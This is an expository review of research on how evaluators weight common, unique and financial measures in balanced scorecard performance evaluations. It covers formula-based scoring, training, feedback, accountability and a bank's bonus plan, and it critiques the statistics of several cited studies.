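Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004), in *Debiasing Balanced Scorecard Evaluations*, changed how evaluators arrived at a rating. Each evaluator rated a manager on sixteen measures, one at a time. A formula multiplied each rating by a preset weight and added the results, and the evaluator could then adjust the total. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. In holistic evaluation, the evaluator reads the whole scorecard and gives a single rating.

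Unani traces the idea to the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, who argued in 1972 that people make more accurate decisions when they express their judgements as numbers and let a mechanical rule combine them. According to Kasingku and Goedono's *The Impact of a Disaggregation Strategy with Supplementary Displays Towards Balanced Scorecard* (2017), Roberts and colleagues also expected people to think harder about each measure if they considered one at a time.

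The total is:

T = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p₁₆r₁₆

Here r₁ is the evaluator's rating of the first measure on a scale from 0 to 100, p₁ is its preset weight, and so on for the other measures. The weights add up to 1. When Pramono and Juniarti (2014) repeated the procedure in Indonesia, the unique measures had 64% of the total weight and the common ones 36%.

Suppose WorkWear does better on the common measures and RadWear on the unique ones. An evaluator gives 80 to every better result and 70 to every worse one. The totals are:

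WorkWear: 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 70 = 73.6

RadWear: 0.36 × 70 + 0.64 × 80 = 76.4

Under the formula, RadWear's manager scores 2.8 points higher than WorkWear's. A holistic evaluator who looked only at the common measures would have scored WorkWear's manager 10 points higher. The unique measures count in the formula whatever the evaluator thinks of them, because the evaluator doesn't choose the weights.

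The formula can't make the evaluator distinguish a good result from a mediocre one, however. Someone who has no idea what counts as a good mystery-shopper rating might give every unique measure about 75. If g is the gap that the evaluator leaves between better and worse results on the unique measures, WorkWear's lead is:

0.36 × 10 − 0.64g = 3.6 − 0.64g

WorkWear is ahead whenever g is less than about 5.6 points. If an evaluator separates the common results by 10 points and the unique ones by 5, the common measures still determine the ranking, even though the formula favours the unique ones. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would have to look at the sixteen separate ratings, because the totals don't show it.

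### Does the formula remove the bias or override it?

Separate scoring may remove part of the bias. An evaluator who rates RadWear's shopper figure against its target isn't comparing the divisions at that moment, so it matters less that common measures are easier to compare. The formula sets the weights, but evaluators may still think the unique measures matter less, and that opinion can affect the outcome wherever they are free to act on it.

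The adjustment at the end is one opportunity for bias. In the example, an evaluator who adds three points to WorkWear's total reverses the ranking. Companies have reason to worry about this. According to Management And Accounting Web, supervisors at one bank used their discretion to ignore scorecard measures when they set bonuses.

Bias can also enter when evaluators set bonuses. Pramono and Juniarti, drawing on Grevinga, note that Roberts and colleagues' evaluators still allocated pay inconsistently after the formula had reduced the bias in their ratings. Pramono and Juniarti asked their own participants to divide 100 million rupiah between the two managers without a rule. The scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the split. In Unani's very similar experiment, the scores explained 62%. The rest could reflect carelessness or what the students thought of the managers apart from the formula.

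To test whether the formula changes how people judge or only overrides the bias, an experimenter could have people score one pair of divisions with the formula and then rate a new pair holistically. The formula would have changed how they judge if they gave unique measures more weight in the holistic ratings than people who had never used it, and would have only overridden the bias if they went back to favouring common measures.

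A company that only wants better ratings may not care about the difference if the preset weights are right, but getting them right is hard. With a 64% weight on the unique measures, each point on them counts almost 1.8 times as much as a point on the common ones. In the earlier example of two managers whose common results had an error variance of 2, that ratio would be best only if the unique results had an error variance of about 1.1. If the unique measures were noisier than that, and no more valuable to the company, the formula would replace a bias towards common measures with a bias against them.

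### Why the Indonesian repeats say little about the bias

Pramono and Juniarti's experiment was one of three at Petra Christian University in Surabaya that used the procedure. It had 40 management students, Unani's had 35 finance students, and Georgina and Juniarti's (2015) had 30 tourism students. All three reports concluded that separate scoring reduced the bias.

None of the experiments had a group that rated the managers holistically, so none could measure a reduction in the bias. The formula guaranteed that the students would use the unique measures. A better experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to use the formula and the other half to rate the same scorecards holistically.

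Georgina and Juniarti's statistical tests have a more serious problem. In their published averages, the common measures contributed 24.9 points to a division's total and the unique measures contributed 47.1. They interpret a test with an F value of 9,822 as showing that the unique measures mattered. (F compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the data.) Their tables give exactly the same value for the test of whether the average contribution is above zero, a test that almost any set of positive scores would pass.

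They interpret an F value of 938 as showing that the common measures mattered, and that value can be reproduced from the gap between the scores for the common measures (24.9) and the unique ones (47.1). The formula would create a gap like this even if the students rated every measure the same. If the weights were 36% and 64%, as in Pramono and Juniarti's experiment, the students' average ratings were about 69 out of 100 for the common measures and about 74 for the unique ones.

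The same coincidence of values appears in Unani's tables, so neither experiment tests whether the students' ratings followed the results on the common and unique measures, which a study of the bias has to test.

In each experiment, about half of the students heard a short review of the balanced scorecard beforehand. The review made no significant difference in the two 2014 experiments, but Georgina and Juniarti found that it raised the scores significantly. The common measures' contribution was 20% higher among students who had the review, and the unique measures' was 17% higher. The review apparently made students more generous on both kinds of measure, without shifting weight towards the unique ones.

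Grevinga's thesis, described earlier, is better evidence that separate scoring helps. The general argument for the formula is also strong, because a fixed weight on unique measures keeps evaluators from ignoring them, as long as they rate each measure with some care.

### Separate scores in a promotion decision

A 2022 study, *Disaggregated versus Holistic Performance Evaluations in a Promotion Setting*, tested separate scoring when the evaluator had a reason to favour someone. The researchers, who summarise the study in the magazine Strategic Finance, asked 120 MBA students to play a shop manager, rate two sales associates and then promote one to assistant manager. One associate was a star salesperson, while the other was better organised and so better suited to the new job.

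Half of the participants gave each associate only an overall rating, and the other half also rated each measure separately. In each half, some participants knew about the promotion before they rated the associates, and others learned of it afterwards.

When participants didn't know about the promotion, the overall ratings were the same under both systems. When they did know, those who rated holistically gave the better-organised associate a higher overall rating than those who rated each measure did. Some participants did this deliberately, to justify the promotion they had in mind. Others did it without realising, because thinking about the promotion drew their attention to the measures that mattered for the new job.

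Separate ratings therefore seem to restrain evaluators who already lean towards one candidate. But the experiment also gives reason to doubt that separate ratings alone would cure the common-measures bias. The evaluators still chose the overall rating themselves, and when no promotion was in view, rating the measures one by one didn't change it. In Roberts and colleagues' procedure, the formula may have been responsible for most of the reduction in bias.

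This inference is uncertain because the study didn't involve common and unique measures. If both evaluators in a pair already weighted the measures sensibly, separate ratings had nothing to correct. Having to rate each measure would help an evaluator more if they were ignoring half of a long scorecard.

### Grouping the measures

The scorecard's four categories also affect how much a result counts. Lipe and Salterio (2002), in *A Note on the Judgmental Effects of the Balanced Scorecard's Information Organization*, found that several good results in one category count for less than the same number spread across the categories.

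Averaging the measures within each category and then averaging the four categories can't explain this. Suppose a division beats its targets by 10% on four measures and exactly meets them on the other twelve. If the four strong results are all customer measures, the customer category averages 10% and the others zero, so the overall average is 2.5%. If each category has one strong result, every category averages 2.5%, and so does the whole scorecard.

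Evaluators must therefore give each further good result in a category less credit than the one before. For example, they might decide after two strong customer results that the division is good with customers, and learn little from the next two. This can be reasonable, because measures such as customer satisfaction and repeat sales tend to rise together, so the second adds less information than it would if the two were unrelated. It is a mistake when the measures in a category are independent. RadWear's online orders and its returns to suppliers are both internal processes, but one could go well while the other goes badly.

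Grouping doesn't by itself favour common measures, because each category in Lipe and Salterio's case has two common and two unique ones. But it could reduce the weight given to unique measures on a real scorecard that has most of them in one category. If a software division's unique measures are nearly all about product development, they will be grouped under internal processes, and evaluators may see four excellent results there as one piece of good news. The division could spread them out only by putting some in categories where they don't belong.

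### Tables and graphs

Many companies give evaluators a separate scorecard for each division. A supplementary display puts the divisions together in one table or graph. Kasingku and Goedono report that in a 2005 study by Dilla and Steinbart, evaluators who received these displays agreed more with one another, and the bonuses they awarded matched their ratings more consistently.

Kasingku and Goedono tested the displays together with separate scoring. They recruited 192 students and kept the 152 who showed they understood the case. Each student saw the results of two clothing divisions in a table, in a graph or on separate scorecards, then gave each division a total score and divided a bonus of 50 million rupiah between the managers.

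The consensus score measures whether students who saw the same version preferred the same division. A score of 1 means everyone agreed, and a group of four split three to one scores 0.25. Consensus was 0.20 higher with tables than with separate scorecards, and 0.12 higher with graphs.

The significance test for this result isn't meaningful. Kasingku and Goedono report an F value of about 6 × 10³⁴, which is only possible if there was virtually no variation within the groups. That would happen if they gave every student their group's consensus score. In effect, they had only four groups per display type, not 152 independent observations.

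Fewer students gave ratings and bonuses that were consistent with each other when they used the displays than when they used separate scorecards. The share was about 17 percentage points lower with graphs and apparently about 8 points lower with tables. (The article prints a much larger figure for tables, but its other figures imply a misplaced decimal point.) Students found the task equally easy with all three formats.

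Even a reliable increase in consensus wouldn't show that the display had reduced the common-measures bias. Evaluators who all ignored the unique measures would agree whenever one division clearly did better on the common ones. Consensus is good evidence of accuracy only if people's errors are unrelated, and a shared bias makes them related.

A table could even make the bias worse. Placing WorkWear's return on sales beside RadWear's makes the common measures easier to compare, but WorkWear's referrals have no counterpart. It might help more to show every result as a percentage above or below target, so that readers can quickly see which results stand out, whether common or unique. Slovic and MacPhillamy's results with equal scales suggest that this would not be enough by itself.

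### What each remedy asks of the company

Some of these remedies require a lot of preparation, and others take up the evaluators' time every year.

| Remedy | Preparation | Work at each evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy information | Write down each division's strategy and link every measure to it | Read one strategy per division |
| Separate scoring with a formula | Choose a weight for every measure on every scorecard | Give sixteen ratings per division |
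| Tables or graphs | Design the display | Almost none |
| Different grouping | Decide which category each measure belongs in | None |

Separate scoring takes evaluators the most work. A head office with ten divisions would need 160 ratings a year. Albright, Burgess and colleagues (2010), who wrote a version of the method for practitioners in *Four steps to simplify multimeasure performance evaluations using the balanced scorecard*, note that scorecards can include 24 measures or more, which would raise the total to at least 240 ratings. Evaluators who hurry through them may give nearly the same rating to every measure they don't understand, which would bring the bias back.

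Many organisations already rate measures separately. The researchers behind the promotion study surveyed 54 supervisors and 52 subordinates, and about 80% said their organisation did so. Respondents generally thought separate ratings were fairer and more useful as feedback, but slower. Their systems typically had only three or four measures, so a full scorecard would take about four times as much work.

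Giving evaluators strategy information is easy, but making it effective is harder, because it reduced the bias in Humphreys and Trotman's experiments only when every measure was linked to strategy. A company can meet that condition by finding better measures or by removing those unrelated to strategy. Removing measures is easy and shortens the evaluators' task, but the company may lose figures it needs for other purposes, such as safety records. It could keep these in a separate report.

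The two main remedies require some of the same preparation. To choose a weight for WorkWear's referrals, someone has to decide how much referrals contribute to its strategy, and an evaluator needs the same information to judge the measure without a formula. Once a company has done this work, it can explain its reasoning to evaluators and use the weights to check their ratings. If nobody at the company can explain why a measure matters, a preset weight hides that problem without solving it.

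## Do training, feedback and accountability reduce the bias?

A company can try to reduce the bias by giving evaluators a reason to work harder, more knowledge of the scorecard or more confidence in the figures, rather than by relying on a formula. Accountability, independent assurance and some kinds of feedback have led evaluators to use unique measures more. The evidence for training is weaker. Only one training experiment had a proper comparison group and also produced the bias. In that experiment, a short lesson changed what students said about their ratings but had no detectable effect on the ratings.

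*Strategi pemitigasian bias pengukuran umum dalam evaluasi balanced scorecard dengan balikan eksplanatori* (Silvia, Utami and Sucahyo, 2016) sorts the possible causes of the bias using a framework that Kennedy published in the 1990s. The framework traces biases in judgement to either effort or data. The data may be internal, such as what the evaluator knows, or external, such as the figures in a report.

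### Justifying the rating and vouching for the figures

Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The effects of assurance and process accountability on managerial judgment*, tested two remedies, each aimed at a different cause of the bias. To increase effort, they required evaluators to justify their evaluations to a superior. To make the data more credible, they supplied an independent third party's assurance report on the scorecard. Either remedy alone increased the use of unique measures.

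The assurance result is the best evidence that distrust contributes to the bias, and the accountability result suggests that evaluators could have made more effort than they did. A simple equation shows how both can be true:

w_u = p t w*

Here w* is the weight a diligent and trusting evaluator would give the unique measures, p is the share of them the evaluator takes in, and t is how much the evaluator believes them, from 0 to 1. If p and t are both 0.5, the unique measures get a quarter of their proper weight, and raising either p or t to 1 doubles that. Assurance has no effect on an evaluator who never reads the unique measures, because p is then zero. So if the equation is roughly right, evaluators without a remedy were reading some of the unique measures and believing them to some extent.

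Each result has another possible explanation. An assurance report covers the whole scorecard, including common measures such as return on sales, so it should shift weight towards unique measures only if evaluators had doubted those more. It may also work by signalling that the company cares about the scorecard, which would make every measure look more important, even those nobody had doubted. An experiment could test this by giving some evaluators a report on only the common measures. If that also raised the weight on unique ones, trust in the data would not be the reason.

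Accountability may work because evaluators guess what their superior wants to hear. The company chose sixteen measures, so an evaluator who expects questions will probably want to be able to discuss all of them. If so, accountability could increase the bias when the superior asks only about return on sales.

### A three-minute lesson

Weiler compared students who had a scorecard lesson with students who had a different lesson, which gave him the untrained group that Dilla and Steinbart's experiment lacked. He recruited 111 undergraduates with little work experience and dropped three who did not finish the ratings. Each student saw one of the two versions of the retailer's results, in which WorkWear was six percentage points ahead on either the common or the unique measures.

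The students rated both managers, divided $100,000 of investment between the divisions, and scored the importance of each measure from 1 to 7. Half of them then watched a three-minute video on the balanced scorecard, which encouraged them to look beyond the financial figures. The other half watched a video on how to use the semicolon. Everyone then rated the same managers again, and Weiler told them that the figures had not changed.

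Weiler also varied how the company described itself. Some students read that head office encouraged the divisions to compete, and others read that the divisions cooperated by sharing customer lists and holding monthly meetings. Weiler reasoned that a company whose divisions compete should use both common and unique measures, because common measures allow direct comparison and unique ones show how well each division is run. He thought a company that wants cooperation should avoid common measures, because ranking divisions against one another encourages rivalry.

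The table shows by how many points the students rated WorkWear's manager above RadWear's.

| | Compete, first rating | Compete, second rating | Cooperate, first rating | Cooperate, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkWear ahead on common measures | 5.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| WorkWear ahead on unique measures | −0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

In the first ratings, the students rewarded WorkWear's manager when the division led on common measures but gave little credit when it led on unique ones. If they had no prior preference for either division, the revealed weights were about 0.87 points for each per cent on the common measures and 0.07 on the unique ones. The kind of measure made a significant difference (p = .041). The company's description had no significant effect (p = .533), so the students either missed the point about cooperation or didn't see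 what it implied for their ratings.

Weiler concluded that the scorecard video partly reduced the bias among students who had read about competing divisions, because they gave WorkWear some credit for its unique results in their second ratings. His evidence is thin, since the averages in the table don't separate the students who learned about scorecards from those who learned about semicolons. The change may have come from looking at the same figures twice. He predicted that the video would reduce the bias in competitive companies but not in cooperative ones, and the test of that three-way interaction found no significant effect (p = .566).

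Weiler also estimated the video's direct effect on the gap between the two managers' ratings at 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.0. But a successful lesson might leave the average gap unchanged, because a student who learned to give less weight to common measures and more to unique ones would narrow the gap when WorkWear led on common measures and widen it when WorkWear led on unique ones. A more informative test is whether the video's effect differed between the two versions, and Weiler found no sign that it did (p = .409). With only 13 or 14 students in each combination of video, version and company description, though, he could have detected only a large effect.

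### What the students said and what they did

In Weiler's results, the students' first-round importance scores averaged 5.06 out of 7 for both the common and the unique measures. Asking the students what they considered would therefore have revealed no common-measures bias, yet their ratings followed the common measures almost exclusively.

The video changed the stated weights further. It raised the importance that students gave to WorkWear's customer, internal-process and learning-and-growth measures by about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and to RadWear's learning-and-growth measures by 0.45. It had no significant effect on the importance of the financial measures, which was already high. It did not raise the importance of unique measures more than that of common ones. The increases were 0.25 for WorkWear's common measures and 0.21 for its unique ones, and 0.27 and 0.08 for RadWear's. This is what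 we would expect from a lesson that all the measures matter.

Weiler concluded that the students continued to rely on financial measures, regardless of what they said. He found that students who raised the importance of WorkWear's financial measures by one point widened WorkWear's lead by 3.5 rating points, while changes in the other categories didn't predict changes in the ratings. The link is significant only at the 10% level, and Weiler ran eight tests (four categories for each of two divisions), so chance alone would produce at least one link that strong more than half the time. The same link appeared in his second experiment, which makes it more credible.

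The ratings can't show whether students shifted weight from financial to non-financial measures, because Weiler spread WorkWear's lead evenly over the four categories. A student who moved all the weight from financial measures to learning and growth would have seen the same lead and had no reason to change the rating. The design works well for separating the weight on common measures from the weight on unique ones, and the mismatch between stated and revealed weights is clearest in that comparison.

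There are several ways to explain that mismatch:

- People may not know their own weights, as Slovic and MacPhillamy's judges may not have.
- "Importance" is ambiguous. A student may think that the personal-shopper programme matters a great deal to WorkWear without meaning that it affected the rating.
- Students may have meant to use a measure and been unable to. Someone who sees a personal-shopper rating of 91.8% against a target of 85% may agree that the measure is important and still have no idea how impressed to be.

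If the last explanation is right, the stated weights are more sensible than the ratings, and a company could use them. If Weiler had averaged WorkWear's results using the students' own first-round importance scores as weights, WorkWear would have beaten RadWear by 3.1 percentage points when it led on the common measures and by 2.9 when it led on the unique ones. This is separate scoring with the evaluators' weights instead of the company's, and it would have almost entirely removed the difference between the two versions.

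Asking evaluators whether they are biased isn't a reliable way for a company to find out. Written justifications aren't reliable either, because an evaluator can mention referrals and order times in a memo without having let either affect the rating. The company would do better to compare past ratings with the results behind them, or to have evaluators rate a few invented divisions that differ on only one kind of measure.

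### Hands-on training

In his second experiment, Weiler used a lesson that required people to apply a message, whereas a three-minute video requires them only to remember it. One group read slides on how to design a scorecard, built a strategy map from a list of goals and measures, and took a five-question quiz. A comparison group had a lesson of similar structure, with a reading-comprehension exercise from a practice college-admission test. The 80 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

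These participants showed no common-measures bias even before the training. They put WorkWear's manager ahead by 5.3 points in one version and 6.4 in the other, and the difference between the versions could easily be due to chance (p = .583). The training had no bias to reduce, so we can't learn from this experiment whether practice works better than a video.

Weiler suggests that the online participants lacked the bias because 73 of them had studied subjects other than business. He suspects that business students rely on measures they know from their courses. If so, the pattern in many scorecard experiments, most of which use business students, would be a preference for familiar measures rather than for common ones in general.

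The results could also mean that participants ignored the figures and simply preferred WorkWear, which would have put it ahead by five or six points in both versions. However, their answers about the divisions' strategies and measures gave no sign of such a preference.

The longer lesson again changed how important participants said the measures were. For each division, it lowered the importance of financial measures by 0.3 to 0.4 points and raised that of learning and growth by about the same amount. But WorkWear's lead was 2.6 points smaller for each point by which participants raised the importance of its learning-and-growth measures. WorkWear was ahead in that category, so giving it more weight should have widened the lead or left it unchanged. Either this link is due to chance or the importance scores are a poor guide to how people rated the divisions.

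Neither experiment shows that a proper course would fail. Dilla and Steinbart taught the scorecard over two class sessions and had their students design scorecards for two businesses. Weiler points out that such a course also gives people time to reflect, and he measured only the immediate reaction to his lessons. He also asked people to rate figures they had rated minutes earlier, and many people don't like to contradict themselves. A better test would give everyone a new pair of divisions to rate a few weeks after the lessons.

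### Feedback that explains, and feedback that only corrects

Slovic and MacPhillamy's participants learned the correct answers and still overweighted the common dimension. Several scorecard experiments have since found that feedback helps. The results probably differ because the feedback gave people different information.

Judges who are shown the correct answer learn that they were wrong but not why. Suppose a judge overweights English enough to cause an error of 0.1 grade points whenever two students' English scores differ by 100, and the difference between students' grades also varies by 0.5 for reasons that no test score predicts. Each prediction will then be wrong mostly because of luck. Even a judge who kept careful records would need about 100 such pairs to distinguish this error from chance (0.5/√100 is 0.05, half the size of the error), and a judge who relied on memory would probably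 never notice it.

In *The effects of task outcome feedback and broad domain evaluation experience*, Krumwiede, Swain and colleagues (2013) gave participants feedback after each round of evaluations. According to Weiler, the feedback identified which measures were leading indicators of future performance, and it reduced the common-measures bias. This made learning easier, because a participant who is told that late orders preceded a fall in sales, for example, doesn't have to work out which of sixteen measures predicted it.

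Feedback of this kind can also replace the correct rating that a scorecard lacks, because a company can find out whether a division did well the following year. That gives evaluators a reason, independent of anyone's opinion about how to use a scorecard, to use a unique measure.

Krumwiede and colleagues found that experienced evaluators were less biased, but this is weaker evidence than the feedback result because the researchers could decide who received feedback but not who had experience. Companies may give supervisory jobs to people who already judge well.

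Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The effects of feedback on performance evaluation*, gave half of their participants suggestions from their supervisor about how to use a balanced scorecard to evaluate performance, before they made any judgements. Kang and Fredin call this task property feedback because it describes the task rather than how well the person did it. Participants who received it used more of the unique measures than those who did not.

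It is less clear what the evaluators had learned. A subordinate who hears from the boss that all the measures matter has good reason to use them all, whether or not they understand why. Kang and Fredin warn that lower-level managers may see direct guidance from the top as pressure. A company may not mind, because it gets ratings that reflect the whole scorecard. But an evaluator who is only complying may give every unique measure some credit without distinguishing informative measures from trivial ones, and may stop using them when the boss loses interest.

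The contrast with 1974 is also puzzling, because Slovic and MacPhillamy's warning was guidance too. One difference is that they told judges what not to do, while the supervisor suggested what evaluators should do. To follow an instruction not to give English extra weight, judges need to know how much weight they are giving it. An instruction to use all the measures is easier to follow, since the evaluator only has to go down the scorecard and make sure each figure has had some influence.

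Explanatory feedback gives people the correct answer and the reasons for it. Silvia and colleagues tested it on 56 Indonesian accounting students who had taken a management accounting course. The students showed the bias in their first ratings and less of it after the feedback. The study compared the same students before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from rating the divisions a second time. Weiler's students gave WorkWear more credit the second time in every version, even though half of them had been taught only about semicolons.

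Research on auditors also suggests that explanations help. Silvia and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Bonner and Walker in which people who received explanatory feedback learned an auditing task better than those who received only the outcome. But outcome feedback worked just as well when people had first learned the rules of the task. If this holds for scorecards, a company could teach its evaluators what each measure is for and then show them how the divisions turned out. That would be cheaper than explanatory feedback, which requires a senior person to write the cases and work through the solutions.

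Experts agree on the solution to an auditing exercise, but a scorecard usually has no agreed solution. A trainer who tells students that they should have given mystery-shopper ratings more weight is expressing the company's view of what matters. To test that view, the company would have to follow its divisions for several years and check which measures predicted later results. The feedback in Krumwiede and colleagues' experiment showed participants which measures did so within a single session.

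## Do evaluators also favour financial measures, and does this happen in firms?

Evaluators often give financial measures more weight than other measures, and supervisors at an international bank did so when they awarded real bonuses. Experiments suggest that this preference is partly separate from the common-measures bias, but they are small. There is almost no evidence from firms of the common-measures bias itself, because a company's records rarely show why a supervisor neglected a measure.

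### Why the two preferences are hard to separate

Weiler pointed out that financial measures are more likely than others to be common and familiar. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, argues that the ideal measure would apply everywhere in a company, so that managers could add it up from the bottom, break it down from the top and compare it across units. He writes that few non-financial measures meet this standard and that financial measures that do are easier to find.

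Outside auditors also check the accounts behind financial measures. An evaluator might rely on return on sales for any of these reasons, and the rating would look the same. Weiler concluded that his students still relied on financial measures after his lesson, but he could not say which reason applied. To separate the two preferences, an experiment has to vary one property while holding the other fixed.

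### Holding one property fixed

Bone and Sholihin, in *Pengaruh Perspektif dan Jenis Ukuran dalam Balanced Scorecard terhadap Evaluasi Kinerja* (2012), ran two experiments in Indonesia. They adapted Lipe and Salterio's case and recruited 150 undergraduates who had taken management accounting. The students rated two divisions from 0 to 100, one selling clothes for teenagers and the other women's work clothes. In the first experiment, the measures that varied were all financial, and some were common and others unique. In the second, they were all common, and some were financial and others were about customers.

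The table shows how far the teenage division's rating was ahead of the work division's. The last column is the difference between the two leads, calculated before rounding.

| Experiment | Measures that varied | Lead when they favoured the teenage division | Lead when they favoured the work division | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Common financial | 7.6 | −6.2 | 13.8 |
| First | Unique financial | 3.3 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
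| Second | Common financial | 8.1 | −7.5 | 15.6 |
| Second | Common customer | 4.1 | −4.0 | 8.0 |

In the first experiment, the common financial measures had a significant effect (p = .001) and the unique ones did not (p = .278). Bone and Sholihin took this as support for a common-measures bias within the financial category. But as with Lipe and Salterio's result, this doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The differences in the table are 8.6 points apart, and the published error figures imply a standard error of about 5.4 for that gap. If the true effects were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

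In the second experiment, the financial and customer measures both had a significant effect. Bone and Sholihin compared them by the share of variation each explained, 34% for the financial measures and 7% for the customer ones. This exaggerates the preference, because the share of variation grows with the square of the effect. In rating points, the financial measures had about twice the effect of the customer ones, and that difference too could be due to chance (p is about .1).

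Both differences are in the direction Bone and Sholihin predicted, which is some evidence that evaluators favour common measures among financial ones and financial measures among common ones. But a preference for familiar measures would also explain both results. The common financial measures were return on sales and sales growth, which accounting students would know. The unique financial measures included new store sales, and the customer measures were repeat sales and customer satisfaction.

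The students gave a lot of weight to those two familiar figures. On the scorecard that Bone and Sholihin printed, the teenage division beat its common financial targets by about 10% and its unique financial targets by about 6%, much the same margins as in Lipe and Salterio's case. If the other division's results mirrored these, a lead of four percentage points on two of the sixteen measures, or half a percentage point averaged over the whole scorecard, was enough to put a division about seven rating points ahead.

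These experiments have some flaws. Bone and Sholihin dropped 61 of the 150 students for failing a check on their understanding of the case. One question was whether it was appropriate for the divisions to use different measures, so the students who remained were probably more open to unique measures than most. The printed scorecard also shows some bad results as good. For example, customers returned 12.4% of purchases against a target of 12%, which is listed as 3.33% better than target. Returns were not among the measures that varied, so this error can't have caused the results, but it may have confused careful readers.

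The data also support the assumption, used in the earlier analysis of Lipe and Salterio's experiment, that the gap between a participant's two ratings has a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation was about 13 in Bone and Sholihin's first experiment and 10.5 in the second.

### The effect of layout

Part of the preference for financial measures may come from how the scorecard is laid out. Cardinaels and van Veen-Dirks (2010), in *Financial versus non-financial information*, compared scorecards that grouped measures under the usual four headings with scorecards that did not. According to Bone and Sholihin, evaluators put more weight on financial measures when the measures were grouped.

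In a second experiment, Cardinaels and van Veen-Dirks added a plus, minus or equals sign to each result to show whether it was above, below or on target. Evaluators who saw the four headings now gave more weight than those who did not to whichever category contained a difference in performance, financial or not.

Evaluators who see financial results grouped together may rely on them because they are the easiest to understand. The signs make every group easy to read, so a column of plus signs under "customer" also stands out. This fits the idea that evaluators neglect measures they can't easily judge. The pattern differs from Lipe and Salterio's 2002 finding that good results count for less when they fall in one category, possibly because the signs draw attention to the cluster.

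Signs don't show how far a result is from its target, so a result 1% above target gets the same plus as one 40% above. They would have been useless in Lipe and Salterio's original case, where every result would have received a plus.

### Judging the manager or the division

Evaluators don't always prefer financial measures. Schiff and Hoffman (1996) found that non-financial measures explained more of the variation in ratings of individual managers of retail departments, while financial measures explained more of the variation in ratings of the departments themselves. Krumwiede, Eaton and colleagues (2008), in *A research note on the effects of financial and nonfinancial measures*, tested for the same pattern in balanced scorecards for several divisions. Non-financial measures clearly affected ratings more than financial ones when participants judged a division's president, but neither kind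 had a clearly greater effect when they judged the division.

Krumwiede and colleagues favour an explanation from attribution theory, which describes how people decide whether a person or the circumstances caused a result. Their participants thought that managers had more control over non-financial measures than over financial ones. A division president can make sure that orders leave the warehouse on time, but sales also depend on the economy and on competitors' prices. If the participants were right, it was sensible to give non-financial measures extra weight, because a measure that a manager controls is better evidence about that manager.

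Bone and Sholihin's second result is harder to interpret because they asked students to rate the divisions but discussed the answers as ratings of managers, so it isn't clear which the students had in mind. Either way, this result conflicts with that of Krumwiede and colleagues, who found no preference for financial measures in ratings of managers or of divisions. The preference probably depends on the measures used and the question asked, and researchers should ask about the manager and the division separately.

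### What a bank's supervisors rewarded

The most detailed evidence from a firm comes from Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, who published *Subjectivity and the weighting of performance measures* in 2003. They spent several years studying the bonus plan at Global Financial Services (GFS), a leading international retail bank. The plan used a balanced scorecard but left supervisors to decide how much each measure should count. The researchers drew predictions from economics and psychology about which measures would get more weight, and compared them with what the supervisors did. Management And Accounting Web summarises the results:

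| Prediction about weight | Did the supervisors' weights fit it? |
|---|---|
| Non-financial measures that predict financial results get more than those that don't | No |
| Financial and non-financial measures differ, in either direction | Financial measures got more |
| Objective measures get more than subjective ones | Yes, except for strategy measures |
| Measures of results get more than measures of what drives them | Yes for financial measures, no for strategy measures |
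| External measures get more than internal ones | Yes, except for strategy measures |
| Measures built from several indicators get more than single items | Yes, except for strategy measures |
| Measures with targets get more than those without | Yes |

The first row matters most for the bank, because the supervisors did not favour the non-financial measures that predicted later financial results. They also considered factors outside the scorecard, ignored measures on it, and changed their criteria between periods. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

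Inexperience and a lack of consequences, the usual objections to experiments with students, don't easily explain the supervisors' behaviour. The supervisors were deciding their own subordinates' pay and could see how those people did over time. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer could tell which of the bank's measures predicted its financial results, so the bank could presumably have done the same and told its supervisors. In the 2013 experiment by Krumwiede, Swain and colleagues, feedback of that kind reduced the common-measures bias.

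Many companies seem not to do this kind of analysis. According to Management And Accounting Web, Ittner and Larcker argued in a separate 2003 article that most companies had not gained the potential benefits of non-financial measures because they failed to identify the right ones, analyse them and act on them. A supervisor who has never seen evidence that employee satisfaction leads to profit has some reason to discount measures of it.

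### Did the bank's supervisors have a common-measures bias?

The bank study provides little evidence about the common-measures bias, because its branches probably all used the same measures. Meyer, who took part in the study, reproduces a single scorecard, dated 1996, for the bank's American retail operations. If every branch reported the same measures, commonness can't explain why supervisors preferred some to others. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that evaluators can favour financial measures even when all the measures are common. But it can't show whether supervisors preferred these measures because they were financial or because they were familiar or verifiable.

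The last row of the table, on targets, gives some support to the evaluability hypothesis. But the bank may have set targets mainly for the measures it cared about most, in which case the supervisors were following its priorities.

Field data also make it harder to estimate weights, because a supervisor knows much more about an employee than the scorecard records. Suppose a supervisor's rating is:

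R = w_F F + w_Z Z

Here F is the financial result and Z is something the researcher can't see, such as how well a branch manager handles staff. If Z tends to rise by k for each extra unit of F, a researcher who compares ratings with financial results alone will estimate the weight on F as:

w_F + k w_Z

If both true weights are 1 and k is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5, which overstates the supervisor's weight on financial results by 50%. This is a concern at the bank because its supervisors used information from outside the scorecard.

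A measure can also seem neglected because it hardly varies. Meyer argues that measures lose variance as people use them, so they become worse at separating good performance from bad. If every branch eventually scores between 90 and 92 for customer service, the score can't explain much of the difference in bonuses, however much supervisors care about service. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the scores that evaluators see.

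### Why the choice of weights matters so much

Meyer reports that measures such as profitability, market share and customer satisfaction are only weakly correlated across firms and business units, and sometimes negatively. Weak correlation is a reason to use several measures, since one would be enough if they all rose and fell together. It also makes the weights matter more. Suppose two measures are uncorrelated, equally variable and normally distributed. A supervisor who looks only at the first and one who weights both equally will disagree a quarter of the time about which of two randomly chosen branches did better. If the correlation were 0.8, they would disagree only a tenth of the time.

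Companies can't easily avoid this by leaving the weights to judgement or fixing them in advance. Meyer writes that people will game a formula, but that if supervisors combine the measures subjectively, employees won't understand how their performance relates to their pay. The complaints at GFS fit his point about subjective weighting.

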